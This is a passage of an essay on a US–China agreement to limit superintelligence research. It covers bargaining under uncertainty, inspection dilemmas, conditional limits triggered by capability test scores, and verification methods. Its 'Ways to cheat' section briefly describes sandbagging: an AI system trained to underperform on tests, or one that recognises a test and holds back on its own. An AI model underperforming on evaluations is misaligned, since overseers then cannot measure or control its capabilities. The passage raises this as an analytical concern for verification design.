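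Doubt about control does the most to make a ban attractive. In the earlier example, each side has an even chance of winning the race. If each optimistically puts its own chance at 60 percent, each expects to gain 10 by racing and refuses the ban, although they cannot both be right. If there is also a 10 percent chance that the winner loses control, which would leave both countries 100 worse off, each expects to lose 2 by racing, and the ban becomes attractive again. An American official who wants a ban would therefore do better to persuade Beijing that superintelligence is hard to control than that it is hard to build.

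### How doubt gets in the way

Governments that do not know what a program is worth can easily overvalue it, as Reagan did with missile defense at Reykjavik. American companies and officials have similar reasons to overvalue superintelligence, and they could demand far too much in return for slowing down.

People who doubt that superintelligence is coming have the opposite problem, since they see nothing to trade for. Thorbecke (2026), in *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?*, reports that Beijing has dismissed some American warnings as "fearmongering". Eric Xu, a chairman of the Chinese technology company Huawei, wondered whether Chinese AI was advanced enough to face the kind of risk that Americans were debating. An American offer of concessions in return for a ban may only make skeptics ask what the Americans know, or what they are trying to prevent China from doing, even though skeptics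 would expect to lose nothing by signing.

The two governments also worry about different things. *AI Armageddon Looks Different From China* (Thorbecke, 2026) observed that the September warning by Chen Yixin, China's intelligence chief, put threats to social stability first and cyberattacks second, and did not mention human extinction. The two governments could still strike a bargain in which Washington offers help against AI-driven influence operations and hacking, which Beijing fears, in return for limits on self-improving systems. But an American promise about influence operations would be very hard to check, and could conflict with free speech if it covered private citizens.

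People who expect whoever wins the AI race to dominate the world permanently are the hardest to satisfy with an agreement, because they want to win and expect the other side to cheat for the same reason. The temptation to cheat also grows as the technology looks more feasible, so an agreement that governments sign because they doubt the technology must still deter cheating after they stop doubting it. If cheating has a 5 percent chance of producing something worth 100, the expected gain is 5, and a modest penalty is enough to deter it. If research elsewhere raises that chance to 60 percent, the expected gain rises to 60 and the same penalty is no longer enough.

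### Inspection that reveals too much

Suspicion of cheating would matter less if inspectors could see everything. Andrew Coe, who with Muhammet Bas modeled preventive attacks on nuclear programs, and Jane Vaynman explain why states refuse to allow this in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020). Arming is wasteful, so rivals should usually be able to agree to arm less. But each needs enough inspection to be confident that the other is complying, and the same inspection can reveal where the other's forces are, how they work and how to defeat them. States can't reach an agreement if any inspection thorough enough to detect cheating would also make a complying state unsafe.

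The room for agreement can be narrow. Suppose a country gains 50 by cheating undetected and loses 30 if inspectors catch it. If *d* is the chance of detection, the country will comply only when 50 × (1 − *d*) is less than 30 × *d*, which means *d* must be above 62.5 percent. Suppose also that the agreement is worth 20 to the country, but that it loses 25 × *d* from the secrets inspection exposes. It will then accept inspection only if *d* is at most 80 percent, so any level between 62.5 and 80 percent works. If the secrets are more sensitive and the loss is 40 × *d*, the country will not accept a chance of detection above 50 percent, and no level of inspection meets both requirements.

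Coe and Vaynman find this problem in Iraq's dealings with inspectors after the Gulf War, in the great powers' arms competition between the world wars, and in the Cold War. Iraq had some reason for concern, because the inspectors had spent years learning where its facilities were, and the United States and Britain bombed it in December 1998, just after the inspectors left.

The risk that inspections will reveal too much looks severe for AI. An inspector who can read a laboratory's code could also learn how to copy its best system, which might be worth more than the entire agreement. A detailed map of data centers would be as useful for sabotage as for verification. Uncertainty about feasibility makes this worse. Inspectors do not know what a path to superintelligence would look like, so they would want to see much more than inspectors who only have to count missile silos.

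Negotiators have sometimes avoided the problem by banning only what they could observe from a distance. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) begins its warnings about AI with the nuclear test ban talks of early 1963, when the United States and the Soviet Union were divided only over how many on-site inspections each would accept per year. The United States wanted seven, and the Soviet Union, which suspected espionage, offered three. That summer they banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, which each could detect without inspectors, and allowed underground tests to continue. Most later American and Soviet tests were underground. An equivalent AI agreement would restrict the largest data centers, which satellites can see, but not research on better methods. Progress would then probably shift toward whatever the agreement left out.

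### Limits that begin at a threshold

A conditional agreement, in which limits apply only if AI crosses an agreed line, could suit governments that disagree about feasibility. Suppose two officials are considering limits on AI research that would cost their country 30 units in lost growth and, if dangerous systems turn out to be possible, prevent a loss of 50. One official thinks there is a 10 percent chance that such systems are possible, and the other thinks there is an 80 percent chance.

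| Agreement | Value to the official who sees a 10% chance | Value to the official who sees an 80% chance |
|---|---|---|
| Limits start now | 0.1 × 50 − 30 = −25 | 0.8 × 50 − 30 = 10 |
| Limits start only if dangerous systems prove possible | 0.1 × (50 − 30) = 2 | 0.8 × (50 − 30) = 16 |

The two officials disagree about immediate limits, but both favor conditional ones. The skeptic accepts them because he expects they will never take effect. His gain is small, so he will reject the agreement if the burden of inspections exceeds 2. If the limits start late and reduce the loss by only 35, the skeptic still gains 0.5 and the believer 4. The believer would then prefer immediate limits, but the skeptic would not agree to them.

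One version could have these terms, with numbers chosen for illustration:

- **Shared tests.** Every three months, and before putting a new system to work on their own research, laboratories in both countries test their best systems, including unreleased ones, on an agreed set of AI research tasks. The score is a time horizon, measured as METR does.
- **Reporting.** Each government reports every computing cluster that draws more than 100 megawatts.
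- **Conditional limits.** At a score of 280 hours, the two governments start emergency talks. At 500 hours, about three months of full-time work, neither may train a stronger system or let AI run AI research without human supervision.
- **Review.** The agreement ends after two years unless both governments renew it.

For simplicity, suppose scores start at METR's latest figure of 27 hours, which has been doubling every 3.6 months.

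If progress stalls, and scores double only once in two years, scores reach 54 hours by the review date. The limits never take effect, and the two countries have paid only for tests and reports. They can renew the agreement cheaply or let it lapse. Having the same test results would also give both governments some protection against exaggerated claims by companies seeking public money.

If progress continues at its recent pace, scores pass 280 hours after about twelve months and 500 after about fifteen. That gives negotiators roughly three months to prepare after the warning, and the limits start nine months before the review date. If Chinese systems are half a year behind, the burden falls more heavily on the Americans at first, because they have to stop while the Chinese catch up to the same limit. American officials would probably demand something in return, and it would be better to agree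 on it before anyone knows exactly how large the lead will be.

A sudden jump is much harder to handle. After six months at the recent pace, scores would be about 86 hours. A new method that multiplied them by ten would take a system to 860 hours between two scheduled tests, without warning. The rule requiring tests before internal use might catch the jump, but only if the laboratory that discovered the method obeys the rule when it has most to gain from delaying the test a few weeks. The government would then have to order its own company to stop despite its large lead. The incident channel could at least carry the news to the other side quickly.

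The agreement would work better if progress were gradual than if it were explosive, which is what believers in decisive advantage fear most. Lower thresholds would help, but they would also trigger the limits earlier and make the agreement less attractive to skeptics.

### Ways to cheat

A laboratory could submit a weaker system, or train its best one to do badly on the tests. A system that can recognize a test might hold back without anyone asking it to. A government could build twelve 90-megawatt sites and report none of them, although together they would draw more than a gigawatt. It could also rent computers in a third country. Counting all the clusters an organization controls, wherever they are, would cover both cases in principle.

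Laboratories could also get around the agreement without secrecy. A laboratory could stop at 490 hours and have a hundred thousand copies of the system work together. It could supervise AI research only nominally. It could also find methods that get more from the same computers, which reports on clusters would not show.

Honest testing would be difficult too. To measure how long a task takes a skilled person, someone with the skill has to do it. If the tests contained 100 tasks of about 500 hours each and three people tried each one, the work would take 150,000 hours, or about 75 years for one person working full-time. The two governments would have to start preparing the tests long before they needed them. They would also have to keep the tasks secret from the laboratories, which could otherwise train their systems on the answers.

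### What verification can show now

Governments can already learn a good deal about AI programs from outside, and much less about what happens inside the machines.

| Method | What it can show | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite images and electricity records | Where large data centers are and roughly how much power they use | What the computers are doing, or many small sites |
| Records of chip sales | Roughly how many foreign chips a country has bought legally | Smuggled chips, and chips a country makes secretly |
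| Signals that time a chip's reply | That a cooperating chip is within a certain distance | The location of a chip whose owner has disabled the check |
| Capability tests | What a system can do at a minimum | The most it can do, or whether a better system exists |
| Records of training, partly recalculated by inspectors | In principle, that a declared training run was what its developer described | Undeclared runs |
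| Inspectors and informants in laboratories | What researchers are working on | Everything they hide, and inspectors may learn valuable secrets |

The timing check relies on the speed of light, which travels about 200 kilometers through optical fiber in a millisecond. A chip that replies within two milliseconds therefore cannot be much more than 200 kilometers away. The check could show that a chip sold to Singapore is not in Beijing without revealing anything about what it computes.

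Yonadav Shavit, in *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), proposed the method based on training records. Chips would occasionally save a copy of the numbers that make up the system they are training. Inspectors would take records from a random sample of chips and repeat parts of the calculation to confirm that the developer had described the training honestly. If a forbidden run used 1 percent of a country's declared chips, inspecting 300 chosen at random would find at least one of them 95 percent of the time. Even inspecting every declared chip would miss a run that used only undeclared ones. No two governments verify each other's AI training this way, and governments that did would need to trust the hardware and software that keep the records.

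Outside methods reveal the fewest secrets, so the two governments could adopt them first. They are good enough to support a rule on reporting very large clusters, since a site of several hundred megawatts would be difficult to build and power unnoticed. But they can't support a ban on research or confirm compliance with Bessent's rule about military decisions. A weapon with a human in charge can look identical to one without, and an army could remove the human with a software update.

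No existing method can show that a very capable system will stay under its owner's control. The conditional agreement does not need such a method to start the limits, because it treats a system's measured abilities as a warning of danger, but it would need one to judge a request to lift them. A laboratory that had reached 500 hours would soon claim that its next system was safe, and the two governments would have no agreed way to test the claim. They could keep extending the limits, or let them expire on the review date whether or not anyone had solved the problem.
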